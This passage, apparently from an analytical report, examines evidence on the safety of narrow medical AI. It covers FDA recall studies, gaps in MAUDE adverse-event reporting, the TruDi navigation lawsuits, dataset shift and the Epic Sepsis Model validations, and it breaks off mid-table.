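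Chen and colleagues looked at root causes, as makers had reported them to the FDA, for 162 recalls of AI devices up to March 2024. They compared these with 43,100 recalls of other 510(k) devices:

| Cause | AI devices | Other 510(k) devices |
|---|---|---|
| Software, all kinds | 46% | 9% |
| Still under investigation | 23% | 9% |
| Device design | 8% | 14% |
| Process control | 7% | 11% |
| Process design | 7% | 2% |
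| Use error | 1% | 1% |
| Everything else | 8% | 54% |

Software therefore caused nearly half of the recalls, and the share would reach 69% if it also caused every recall still under investigation. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* attributes 75% of its 113 recalls to software, perhaps because it sorted them by the description of the fault rather than the maker's official cause.

Even "software" covers much more than AI. A medical AI device contains a trained model and a lot of ordinary code that fetches scans, matches them to patients, displays results and sends alerts. The software faults in *Benefit-Risk Reporting* include scans that were lost or sent to several patients' records, wrong doses of medication, and delays in starting equipment. The lost scans, at least, sound like ordinary programming errors. Other recalls involved a short battery life, a broken tilt mechanism, and noise loud enough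 to damage hearing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the FDA's public data lack detail on software faults and on how models perform over time. Nobody seems to have established how many of these recalls happened because a trained model gave wrong answers, and it may not be possible to do so from the public records.

The part of the program that failed matters for the argument about narrow AI, even though it makes no difference to a patient whose scan ends up in somebody else's record. Programmers have known for decades how to test code that matches scans to patients. Recalls for faults of that kind fit the claim that engineers can make narrow AI safe with methods they already know, but they count against the claim that the products in use are already safe. Recalls caused by the model itself would be evidence against both claims.

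Ren and colleagues point to a different cause, concluding that departures from the devices' expected use "most often triggered recalls". Of the 43 recalled devices, 12 had at least one report or safety notice about a usage problem, more than for any other type of problem. Makers had recalled 39% of all 31 devices with such a report. After adjustment for other factors, usage problems were associated with about three times the risk of recall, though the 95% interval ran from 0.97 to 10.71.

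But a usage report about a device isn't necessarily the reason for its recall. When makers had to name the cause, they blamed use error for only two of the 162 recalls in Chen and colleagues' study. Misuse may often result from a confusing design, which the maker then records as a design fault. Popular devices may also collect more reports of every kind and more recalls. In either case, "triggered" is too strong a word, but the link deserves attention because limiting a device to a specific purpose protects patients only if people use it for that purpose.

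### Do missing clinical studies lead to recalls?

In Ren and colleagues' data, 7.8% of devices without a clinical study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of devices with one. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of recall (recalled devices divided by devices not recalled) were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for those with it (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. Ren and colleagues' raw counts, before any adjustment, give a similar odds ratio of about 3.2.

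Tinglong Dai, a researcher on the Lee study, told MedTech Dive that the lack of required studies was "one of the most important drivers of the recalls". Devices with and without studies may differ in other ways that affect recalls, which weakens his claim as an argument for demanding more evidence before sale.

Hardware is the most obvious candidate to explain part of the link between missing clinical studies and recalls. Makers recalled 29 of the 239 devices that combined software with equipment (12.1%), compared with 14 of the 664 that were software alone (2.1%). This was the largest association Ren and colleagues found. After adjustment, combined devices were recalled at 4.45 times the rate of software alone (a hazard ratio, with an interval of 1.92 to 10.66). A maker can often clear a new model of scanner on engineering tests, without a clinical study. If many of the devices without studies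 were scanners, some of the apparent effect of missing studies comes from having more parts that can break. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware.

Little of the gap remained once Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and many other characteristics. The hazard of recall was 1.39 times as high for devices whose documents did not reveal whether a study existed, but the interval of 0.84 to 3.52 includes no effect. For a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported problems, they estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a study and 4.9% without one, with intervals that overlap almost entirely. Ren and colleagues still describe missing information as one of the most significant factors, because they accepted any factor with at least an 80% probability of raising the risk. That is a lenient standard, especially for a model with more than 30 candidate factors and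 only 43 recalled devices.

On the other hand, the analysis may have adjusted for too much, because its model included the problems that users and makers reported after sale. If a poorly tested program gives more wrong results and the maker recalls it after hospitals complain, adjusting for the complaints hides part of the effect of poor testing. The true effect of a missing study could well lie between the threefold gap in the raw figures and the much smaller gap after adjustment.

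The most useful predictor in *PROACTIVE-AI*, a tool for predicting recalls, was the number of patients in a device's clinical trial. But the tool is based on Lee and colleagues' data, so it has the same gaps and is not independent confirmation.

Recalls were even more strongly associated with the type of company than with missing studies. Companies listed on the stock market made 53% of the AI devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events and almost 99% of the recalled units. The odds of recall were 5.9 times as high for their devices as for other companies' devices. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too quickly. Another possible explanation is that large companies sell more scanners to more hospitals, and more users will find more faults. A large company is also likely to have dedicated staff to handle complaints. Dubin and colleagues make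 the point about more users for devices in general, and note that researchers have no ready way to adjust for how heavily hospitals use a device.

Manufacturers had to supply clinical evidence for all high-risk devices, but Mooghali and colleagues found few consistent links between the strength of that evidence and later recalls. The one exception was whether the main study had a comparison group. Class I recalls affected 33.3% of devices whose study had none, but only 6.3% of those whose study compared patients treated with and without the device over the same period. This suggests that good studies help but still miss many faults.

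Lee and colleagues therefore favour requiring prospective testing, or granting clearances that lapse unless the maker produces confirming data, while Mooghali and colleagues put more weight on monitoring devices after they are sold. Doing both seems justified for AI, since a prospective accuracy test could catch some of the faults that now appear in the first year.

### Is a recall a failure or a repair?

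A recall also shows that somebody noticed a fault and acted on it, as the third and fourth conditions for calling narrow AI safe require. A field with no recalls would be more worrying than one with a few. On this view, a 6% recall rate is a sign that people are finding and fixing faults, as they do in ordinary engineering.

The main evidence against this view is that 108 of the 182 events (59%) were still unresolved when Lee and colleagues finished their study, 20 of them after more than three years. But "unresolved" means only that the FDA had not formally terminated the recall. The agency terminates a recall once it is satisfied that the maker has made all reasonable efforts to correct or remove the product, and a hospital may have installed the fix long before then.

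Paperwork probably explains much of the backlog. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called for changes to the FDA's oversight in *Medical Device Recalls* (2025). FDA officials told the auditors that they often lacked the staff for recall work, according to MedTech Dive. They deal first with the riskiest recalls and the earliest stages, and leave termination on the "back burner". Devices without AI have a similar backlog. Only 44% of the recalls in Mooghali and colleagues' study had ended by July 2025, compared with 41% for AI devices.

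So the open recalls are poor evidence that makers leave faulty AI in place. They are still a problem for the optimistic view, because the FDA confirms that a correction worked when it terminates a recall, and it had not yet done so in 108 cases. The officials also said that the staff shortage often kept them from reviewing makers' progress reports or visiting sites.

The median of 458 days runs from authorisation to recall, so it does not show when a fault began or when anyone first noticed it. A fault present from the first day could have affected patients for well over a year. If the fault arrived with an update the week before the recall, the maker responded quickly. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues separate these cases.

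They also don't break down their recalls by severity class, which makes it hard to judge how much harm the faults could have done. Even the class would be an imperfect guide to harm. Dubin and colleagues describe a metal hip implant whose Class II recall had a much larger effect on public health than the Class I recall of a surgical stapler cleared in the same year. They also mention Essure, a contraceptive implant that raised major safety concerns but was never formally recalled, although its maker later withdrew it from the market.

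A low recall rate is hard to interpret because it can mean either that devices work well or that nobody is checking them. In Mooghali and colleagues' study, 40.0% of the devices that had to undergo further study after approval had a serious recall, compared with 22.6% of the others. The FDA may have required more study of the devices that worried it most, but researchers are also more likely to find faults in a device if they study it after sale. Dubin and colleagues note that such studies are more common for high-risk devices than for those with 510(k) clearance, the route that nearly all AI devices take. About half of the recalled AI devices in Ren and colleagues' study had no matching problem report or safety notice.

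## What harms have been reported, and what do the reports miss?

A maker can recall a device only for a fault that somebody has noticed. In the United States, people who suspect that a device has hurt a patient can report it to the FDA, which adds the reports to its public database, MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls MAUDE the FDA's central tool for tracking the safety of AI devices after sale. The reporting rules apply only to devices, so the evidence in this section is about authorised products.

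### Who reports, and what a report proves

The FDA receives more than two million reports a year about all kinds of device. Companies and hospitals have to file some of them, and anybody else may do so. The FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* sets out the duties:

| Who | Suspected death | Serious injury | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Must tell the FDA | Must tell the FDA | Must tell the FDA if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury |
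| Importer | Must tell the FDA and the maker | Must tell the FDA and the maker | Must tell the maker, on the same condition |
| Hospital, nursing home or outpatient clinic | Must tell the FDA and the maker | Must tell the maker, or the FDA if the maker is unknown | May report |
| Individual doctor, patient or carer | May report | May report | May report |

Makers normally have 30 days to report, or five if they need to act quickly to prevent substantial harm to the public.

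Suppose the imaginary head-scan program misses a bleed, the radiologist finds it an hour later, and the patient recovers. The hospital has no duty to report the miss, because nobody died or suffered a serious injury. If the radiologist tells the maker, the maker must decide whether the miss was a malfunction. The program normally misses one bleed in ten, so the maker could reasonably decide that it was not. If the patient dies, the hospital must report the death only if somebody suspects that the program contributed, and a radiologist who also missed the bleed may blame themselves instead.

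The FDA warns that a report about a medical device is not evidence that the device caused the event. It also says reports alone cannot show how common a problem is, because many events go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, and nobody knows how often people use each device.

The number of reports can also differ from the number of events. Reuters notes that the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident. But for many devices, including 552 of the 903 AI devices that Ren and colleagues studied, makers may file a single summary covering a group of similar malfunctions.

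### The TruDi navigation system

The TruDi Navigation System, an authorised device, shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021, about three years after it went on sale, its supplier Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the device. According to Acclarent, the new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

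In February 2026 Reuters published an investigation that compared the reports from before and after the change:

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | About three years | About four years, to late 2025 |
| Reports of malfunctions and injuries | 8 | At least 100 |
| People reported injured | 1 | At least 10 |

Most of the later injury reports alleged that TruDi had given surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. Fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two more patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

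Both stroke patients sued in Texas. The first had her operation in June 2022 and the second in May 2023. According to a fundraising appeal, the first patient later spent five days in intensive care, where doctors removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell. According to one of the suits, the product was "arguably safer before" the software changes. The second patient alleges in her suit that Acclarent's president wanted AI as a marketing tool, that the company aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology, and that it went ahead despite a surgeon's warning of unresolved problems. Reuters could not verify these claims, partly because a court order restricts access to the supporting material.

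Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said there was "no credible evidence" that TruDi or its AI caused the alleged injuries. In Integra's view, the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong. Both suits were still under way when Reuters published its article.

The FDA received fewer than three reports a year before the change and about 25 a year afterwards, roughly a ninefold increase. But public records don't show how many operations surgeons performed with TruDi in either period. Suppose they used it 1,000 times a year before the change and 9,000 times a year after it. The rate would be about one report for every 370 operations in both periods, and the AI might have made no difference. If use had only doubled, to 2,000 operations a year, the rate would have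 risen to one report for every 80 operations, and greater use alone would not explain the increase.

Reporting habits may have changed too. After a patient has had a stroke, surgeons and company staff are more likely to report a small navigation error they would once have ignored. A lawsuit gives a company another reason to file reports. This could explain many of the extra malfunction reports, but it explains the strokes less well, since a hospital would find it hard to overlook a torn artery in either period.

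Even if the new version was more dangerous, the trained model might not be the reason. Any navigation system has to track the surgeon's instruments, with or without AI, and most of the injury reports alleged errors in the instruments' position. The feature that Acclarent advertised has a different task, which is to label anatomy and plan a path. A labelling error could mislead a surgeon about what lies next to an instrument, but so could an ordinary tracking fault. The update might also have introduced a bug into the older code. The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations that led to lawsuits, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the device from how he used it.

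To find out whether the AI was to blame, investigators would need the number of operations performed with each software version, and recordings that compare the displayed position of the instruments with their true position. MAUDE has neither, so its reports could hardly have provided credible evidence against the AI. Integra may be right that there is no such evidence, but that doesn't rule out that the AI was to blame.

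### What larger collections of reports contain

Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. That is about one in 7,000 of the reports for all devices, which number more than two million a year. At least 115 of the 1,401 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

Most reports about AI devices describe malfunctions without an injury. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* counted 489 reports for 36 of the 691 devices it covered: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Babic and colleagues studied 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, including 857 malfunctions, 84 injuries and two deaths. But the FDA's categories don't reliably show what happened. In both of the death reports Babic and colleagues found, a relative had told the maker of a blood glucose monitor that a user had died. One death turned out to be unrelated to the monitor,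 and there was no sign that the monitor was involved in the other.

The injury category has similar problems. In January 2019 a program that estimates blood flow from heart scans gave a patient a negative result. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and doctors found that the result had been wrong. The maker reported an injury, then traced the mistake to a human analyst who had worked on the case. This can reasonably be counted as a product failure, since the patient received a wrong result whichever part of the process caused it, but it provides little evidence about the safety of the trained model.

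Two products account for 594 of the 943 reports, or 63%. One is a laboratory machine that identifies microbes by comparing them with a library of known profiles. Most reports about it describe misidentifications, many of which seem to result from gaps in the library. The other is a blood glucose monitor, whose users reported wrong readings, including one user who had used expired test strips. Babic and colleagues warn that these products are not necessarily worse than others, because their makers may just report problems more diligently.

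The paper also states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports on AI devices, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own table, where the four largest product types together make up only 82%. Even 82% is high enough to make averages misleading, because any statistic about "AI devices" in MAUDE mostly describes a handful of products.

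In an older set of 266 reports, from 2015 to October 2021, a single mammography machine accounted for 184. Of the 266, 16% described actual harm and another 4% described near misses, according to *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026), a review of how medical AI can hurt patients. More than half of the 43 harmful events involved extra exposure to X-rays, often because a scan had failed and staff had to repeat it. Moving machinery struck three patients. Only 25 of the 266 reports mainly concerned wrong results from an algorithm.

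The way people used the devices was the main cause of only 18 of these 266 reported events, but 10 of those 18 (56%) harmed somebody. The other 248 mainly involved a fault in the device, and a smaller share of them, 33 (13%), harmed somebody.

Six of the 18 concerned a heart monitor sold directly to consumers. It was designed to detect irregular rhythms and could not detect heart attacks. One of the six was a labelling complaint from a buyer whose pacemaker made the device unsuitable. The other five came from people who used it while having heart attacks and received the result "normal sinus rhythm", which may have been correct, because the heart can keep a regular rhythm during an attack. At least one of them delayed going to hospital because of the result. The maker pointed out that the labelling excluded heart attacks and classed these five events as use errors. The events are a serious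 problem for the idea that a bounded purpose makes a system safe, because the labelling stated the limit accurately and frightened people with chest pain still used the monitor to find out whether their heart was all right.

Later reports about wrong answers are harder to interpret. In June 2025 somebody told the FDA that Sonio Detect, a program for prenatal ultrasound, mislabelled fetal structures and associated them with the wrong body parts. The report mentioned no patient harm, and the program's owner, Samsung Medison, told Reuters that the report did not indicate a safety issue.

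At least 16 other reports claimed that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one event. It blamed some of the others on how the data were displayed and on confused users, but declined to explain every case in full. Medtronic may well be right, but outsiders cannot check its conclusion because the company was investigating its own product.

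### What the reports leave out

Many reports lack basic facts. Babic and colleagues compared the gaps in reports about AI devices with those in reports about devices in general:

| Missing information | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| When it happened | 32% | 22% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

At least 65% of the AI reports also did not state whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports in general. Location matters a great deal for AI because a program may work at one hospital and fail at another. Without a date, nobody can tell how long the report took to arrive or whether the fault began after a software update. Manufacturers often cannot fill these gaps. In one case the user of a glucose monitor refused to help the company investigate, and in another the user never replied.

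In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports and judged that AI might have contributed to the reported problem in 108 of them (25%). Another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell.

Reports with little detail may conceal serious faults. Ren and colleagues identified 18 AI devices with at least one report or safety notice classed as "insufficient information", and makers had recalled half of them. The sample is small, and heavy use may explain part of the link between vague reports and recalls, but it would be unwise to treat a vague report as harmless.

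The standard information about a device usually doesn't show that it contains AI. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 20 databases around the world in May 2025 and found that most had no label for AI devices. The FDA keeps a separate list by hand, but Ong and colleagues doubt that every device on it belongs there. To count AI incidents, a researcher therefore has to start with a list of products and search for each one by name. The count depends on the list and on how reporters spelled the names, which is one reason the totals above differ so much.

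A product's name also doesn't identify its software version. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, found that 44.9% of FDA-authorised AI devices for radiology had received a software update. If a report about one of these devices omits the version, an investigator may not know whether the fault was in the software the FDA reviewed or in a later version.

### Failures that never become reports

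If MAUDE were a good alarm, most devices with serious enough faults to need a recall would have at least one report. Ren and colleagues checked this for 903 AI devices. They searched both MAUDE and the field safety notices from 18 European countries, in which makers announce corrections to their products:

| Where a report or notice appeared | Devices | Recalled in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Both sources | 16 | 8 |
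| European notices only | 25 | 7 |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 |
| Neither | 826 | 22 |

Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching MAUDE report or European notice, and only 14 had a matching MAUDE report. The European notices are not fully independent evidence, because a maker that corrects a product in the United States may have to announce the same correction in Europe.

Not all of the 22 are failures of reporting. A maker can find a fault in its own tests and fix it before anybody gets hurt, which is how a good system should work. Some of the devices may never have been sold in Europe. Ren and colleagues also matched reports by maker and product name, so they could have missed reports under different names. But even if half of the apparent gaps have innocent explanations, a regulator that relied on MAUDE would still have had no warning about a large share of the faulty devices.

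The 826 devices with neither a report nor a notice are harder to judge. Some are probably very safe, and hospitals may hardly use others. Babic and colleagues warn against reading a low count as a low risk. They cite a system that sends alarms from patients' monitors to staff. It had only two reports, but both described a failure to deliver emergency alerts to the right people. Nobody was seriously harmed, but a repeat could have killed someone.

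Clinicians often don't connect an injury with a device, don't know how to report it, or work in places where reporting is rare, according to *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* (2024), the plan for a review of adverse event reports. These problems affect all devices, but a program's wrong answer is easier to overlook than a broken scanner.

The reporting system is also designed around single events, while many faults in AI show up only across groups of patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If he turns out to be healthy, the estimate may still have been right, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if only 30 of 100 patients given that estimate have the disease, it is far too high, and a report about any single patient would not reveal the error.

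The head-scan program could fail in the same way. If a new scanner made it miss ten of every 50 bleeds instead of five, the extra misses would look just like the expected ones. Several radiologists on different shifts might also each handle only some of the missed cases, so none of them would notice anything unusual.

Reports also miss programs that are useless. Babic and colleagues imagine a program meant to help emergency doctors decide whom to treat first that doesn't improve their work. The doctors would probably ignore it, and they would have little reason to call this a malfunction, so the maker would have nothing to report. The FDA could go on believing that the program worked well, even though a patient who might have benefited from a better one got no help.

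MAUDE omits software outside the FDA's authority altogether. A developer who decides that a program isn't a device will also conclude that they have no duty to report injuries. If a hospital thought Epic's sepsis tool had delayed a patient's treatment, it could complain to Epic or record the incident internally, but device-reporting rules would not require the hospital or Epic to tell the FDA. MAUDE therefore cannot show whether unregulated tools in routine use hurt more or fewer patients than authorised devices.

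These gaps don't establish that medical AI causes much hidden harm. Sebin and Karaman Sebin conclude that nobody has a reliable estimate of how often it injures patients, and the reported counts could be too high or too low. Some reports attribute deaths to AI devices that had nothing to do with them. But the claim that narrow AI in use is already safe needs positive evidence, and a small number of reports is not good evidence of safety when the reporting system misses so much.

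### What would improve reporting?

The FDA has begun to replace MAUDE. On 11 March 2026 it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which brings together reports on drugs, devices and other products. The FDA admitted in its announcement that its older systems were fragmented and had created "blind spots". It planned to add device reports by the end of May, according to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis. If the device section works like the one for drugs, outsiders will be able to sort and graph reports, and to see new ones almost immediately rather than wait for periodic updates, as they did with MAUDE.

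AEMS should help researchers find existing reports, but it won't capture problems that nobody reports. Morgan Lewis notes that the reporting duties have not changed and expects more people to misread the data. For example, a graph of TruDi reports by year would show anyone the ninefold rise, but not the number of operations.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose a more useful change, which is to record different facts. Their ideal report on an AI incident would include:

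- the product, its software version and its intended use
- the state of the data that went in
- the program's answer, and how uncertain it was
- what the clinician did in response
- what happened to the patient
- the number of times people had used the system, where somebody can count them

For TruDi, knowing just the version and the number of uses would make it much easier to tell whether operations became riskier after the update. The clinician's response would help to distinguish a bad answer from a good answer that somebody misunderstood. But longer forms take more time, and busy hospital staff already leave many events unreported. Ideally, the software would record the version, inputs and number of uses automatically, so that people would only have to describe what happened to the patient.

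Babic and colleagues would go further and have makers send the FDA an update every three months. Makers would describe important changes in the data behind the program or in how hospitals use it, and check whether similar patients get similar answers. These updates could reveal faults that no single report would show. Makers would have to do much of the work, but they may not know when a hospital's patients have changed and would need the hospital's help to find out.

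They also suggest that independent investigators examine serious injuries and deaths before anybody files a report. That would have kept the two unrelated deaths out of the statistics. But a thorough investigation can easily take longer than 30 days, and in the meantime other hospitals would keep using a device that might be dangerous. It seems better to publish the first report quickly and correct it later.

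Any of these reforms would need expert staff, and the FDA has lost some of its top AI experts. Current and former employees told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one of its research units left or lost their jobs in early 2025. Their work included trying to "break" the models in new devices and checking whether performance got worse over time. Another unit, which wrote policy on digital devices, lost about a third of its staff of 30. The health department replied that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards as before and is still recruiting.

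Europe's records are less accessible to the public. The EU will require manufacturers to report incidents to EUDAMED, its shared database of medical devices, once that part of the system opens. It had not opened when Ong and colleagues did their survey in May 2025, and each country still kept its own records. France and Germany, for example, published lists of recalls or corrections in their own languages. A doctor who wanted to know whether a program had failed in another country might have had to search more than a dozen websites.

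Britain's public register of medical devices does not show product names, and safety notices are on a separate government website that has limited search functions. The Cumberlege review, an independent inquiry into harm from medicines and medical devices, found serious weaknesses in how the country monitored devices after sale, and recent changes to the law followed. Ong and colleagues, whose team includes a member of the British regulator, want national databases to use common labels for AI and eventually share their safety data. They call this a long-term aim because it would require money, staff and agreement between governments.

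The American College of Radiology's ASSESS-AI registry aims to gather data from hospitals on how AI programs perform in everyday use, without waiting for complaints. Such a registry could count a program's correct answers as well as its mistakes, and so supply the total that MAUDE lacks. It could also compare hospitals, if enough of them take part and they check what happened to the patients whose scans the program did not flag.

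## Does a model that passed its tests work at the next hospital?

A registry that compares hospitals is worth building only if the same program can perform well at one hospital and badly at another. The usual cause of such a gap is dataset shift, a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. Researchers look for the effects of dataset shift through external validation, testing a model on patients from places that did not supply its development data.

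### What changes from one hospital to the next

Statisticians write x for what a program receives, such as a head scan, and y for whether the patient has the condition. Any of three things can change.

Three things can change from one hospital to the next. The first is P(x), the mix of inputs. The next hospital may have older patients or another make of scanner, so the program gets many images of a kind that was rare in its training data. The second is P(y), how common the condition is. The third is P(y|x), the chance that a patient with a given input has the condition. For example, doctors often order a lactate blood test when they suspect sepsis. At a hospital that orders it only on suspicion, the order is itself a sign of sepsis, but at one that orders it for everybody in the emergency department, the same entry in the record is only weak evidence of sepsis.

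Anyone can work out the effect of a change in P(y), as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. Take the imaginary head-scan program again, with its 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity:

| Patients with the condition | True alarms per 1,000 patients | False alarms per 1,000 patients | Positive predictive value |
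|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

A maker that tests the program in a specialist clinic can truthfully report that half its alarms are right, but if a general clinic buys the program because of that result, almost all the alarms there will be wrong.

The three changes overlap. When a disease becomes rarer, a flagged patient is less likely to have it, so P(y|x) falls too. Statisticians usually use the third category only for changes that prevalence alone cannot explain. Those changes are harder to predict because sensitivity and specificity may also change, and a hospital can only find out how much by testing.

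### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

A model in training learns to use whatever features help it match the labels, and these may not be signs of the disease. If most of the scans with bleeds came from one emergency department's scanner, the model could score well by recognising that scanner's images. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The usual test, on scans set aside from the same hospitals, will not expose it, because the shortcut works on those scans too.

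The best-known demonstration is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). It used neural networks trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). These were research models that no clinic relied on. About a third of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with about one in a hundred at the NIH. A rule that rated every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH one, using no information about the lungs, had an AUROC of 0.86.

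The networks could have used such a rule, because they could identify which hospital an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image. A network trained on both hospitals' X-rays had an AUROC of 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.82 on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana. Performance was significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals in three of the five comparisons that Zech and colleagues made.

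### The first Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model is the most closely studied case outside the laboratory. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model is a fairly simple statistical formula that turns a patient's records into a score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour. Epic built it on data from 2013 to 2015, covering about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

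The sepsis model was not an authorised device when researchers collected the data for the main studies of it, between 2018 and 2022. MedTech Dive reported that the FDA first authorised an AI tool for sepsis in April 2024, and that tool came from another company.

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). At the hospital's cut-off of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis.

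Many reports of the study, including the university's own, misread the AUROC to mean that the model was right 63% of the time. The AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients, not how often it is right.

The model did flag 183 people with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays with an alert. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what staff have to do in response to each alert. If a nurse can dismiss one in a few seconds, 38 alerts might be acceptable to get one patient treated sooner. If each alert leads to blood tests and precautionary antibiotics, they probably aren't.

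### Why did the numbers differ so much?

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributed the gap to differences in what Epic and Singh's team had measured. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had counted it as starting when a clinician intervened. Singh's team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and left out alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. The university paraphrased Singh as saying that "Epic isn't wrong in their analysis". Dataset shift, in which a model built on three health systems fails at a fourth, may therefore not explain the whole gap.

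A later study at the same hospital shows how much the timing matters. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, took 77,582 stays and scored the model three times, each time cutting off its predictions at an earlier point:

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
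| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any order for sepsis tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, a doctor had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. The model's inputs included antibiotics, so its score could rise because a doctor had already acted. This is a kind of shortcut learning in which the model picks up signs of the doctor's suspicion rather than of the hospital's scanner. Doctors mostly already know what they could learn from a high score at that stage, and before they had acted, the model did no better than guessing.

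Leakage of this kind is only part of the explanation, because any model has less data early in a stay. The typical sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record when treatment began, and 79 when the criteria were met. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15 over the same interval. The shortage of early data may therefore account for more than half of the Epic model's drop.

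All three rows of the table come from one hospital, and the result in the top row is better than any Epic had claimed, so the model's poor performance was probably not due to Michigan's patients. The model might well have done as badly at the hospitals that supplied its data. Testing there whether it warned doctors in time could have exposed the same problem that external validation did.

Differences between hospitals also mattered. Researchers from Michigan and two other universities compared the model's performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 encounters from 2020 to 2022. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Sepsis is hard to pick out among people who are already very ill, so the model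 was least reliable in the hospitals that most needed it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across the published studies.

Epic defended the model by comparing it with SIRS, an older checklist of symptoms that hospitals had used before. Its director of nursing told Healthcare IT News, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, that the model alerted for 27% fewer patients than SIRS while catching more sepsis. The comparison is reasonable because a hospital that switches the model off will probably go back to something like SIRS. One before-and-after study linked the model to 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital. But that study identified sepsis from billing codes, and hospitals that start looking harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which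 lowers the death rate even if no more patients survive.

A low AUROC also doesn't establish that the model hurt people. Sebin and Karaman Sebin warn against treating every technical failure as an injury, because external validation can reveal a hazard without showing that harm followed. A patient whom the model missed was no worse off than in a hospital without it, unless the staff took the lack of an alert as a sign that the patient was well. The studies do establish that hundreds of hospitals installed a warning system without good evidence that its warnings came in time.

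### The revised model

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper came out, and released it in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that it had adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis that did not exist when it developed the first model. Sepsis-3 appeared in 2016, two years before the first model went on sale. In a larger change, each health system now trains the model on its own past patients before using it.

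Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The team included Singh and others who had criticised the first version. Two of the four systems had switched to the new model in 2023, before the FDA had authorised any AI for sepsis. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found the cut-off at each one that caught 60% of the sepsis cases:

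| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
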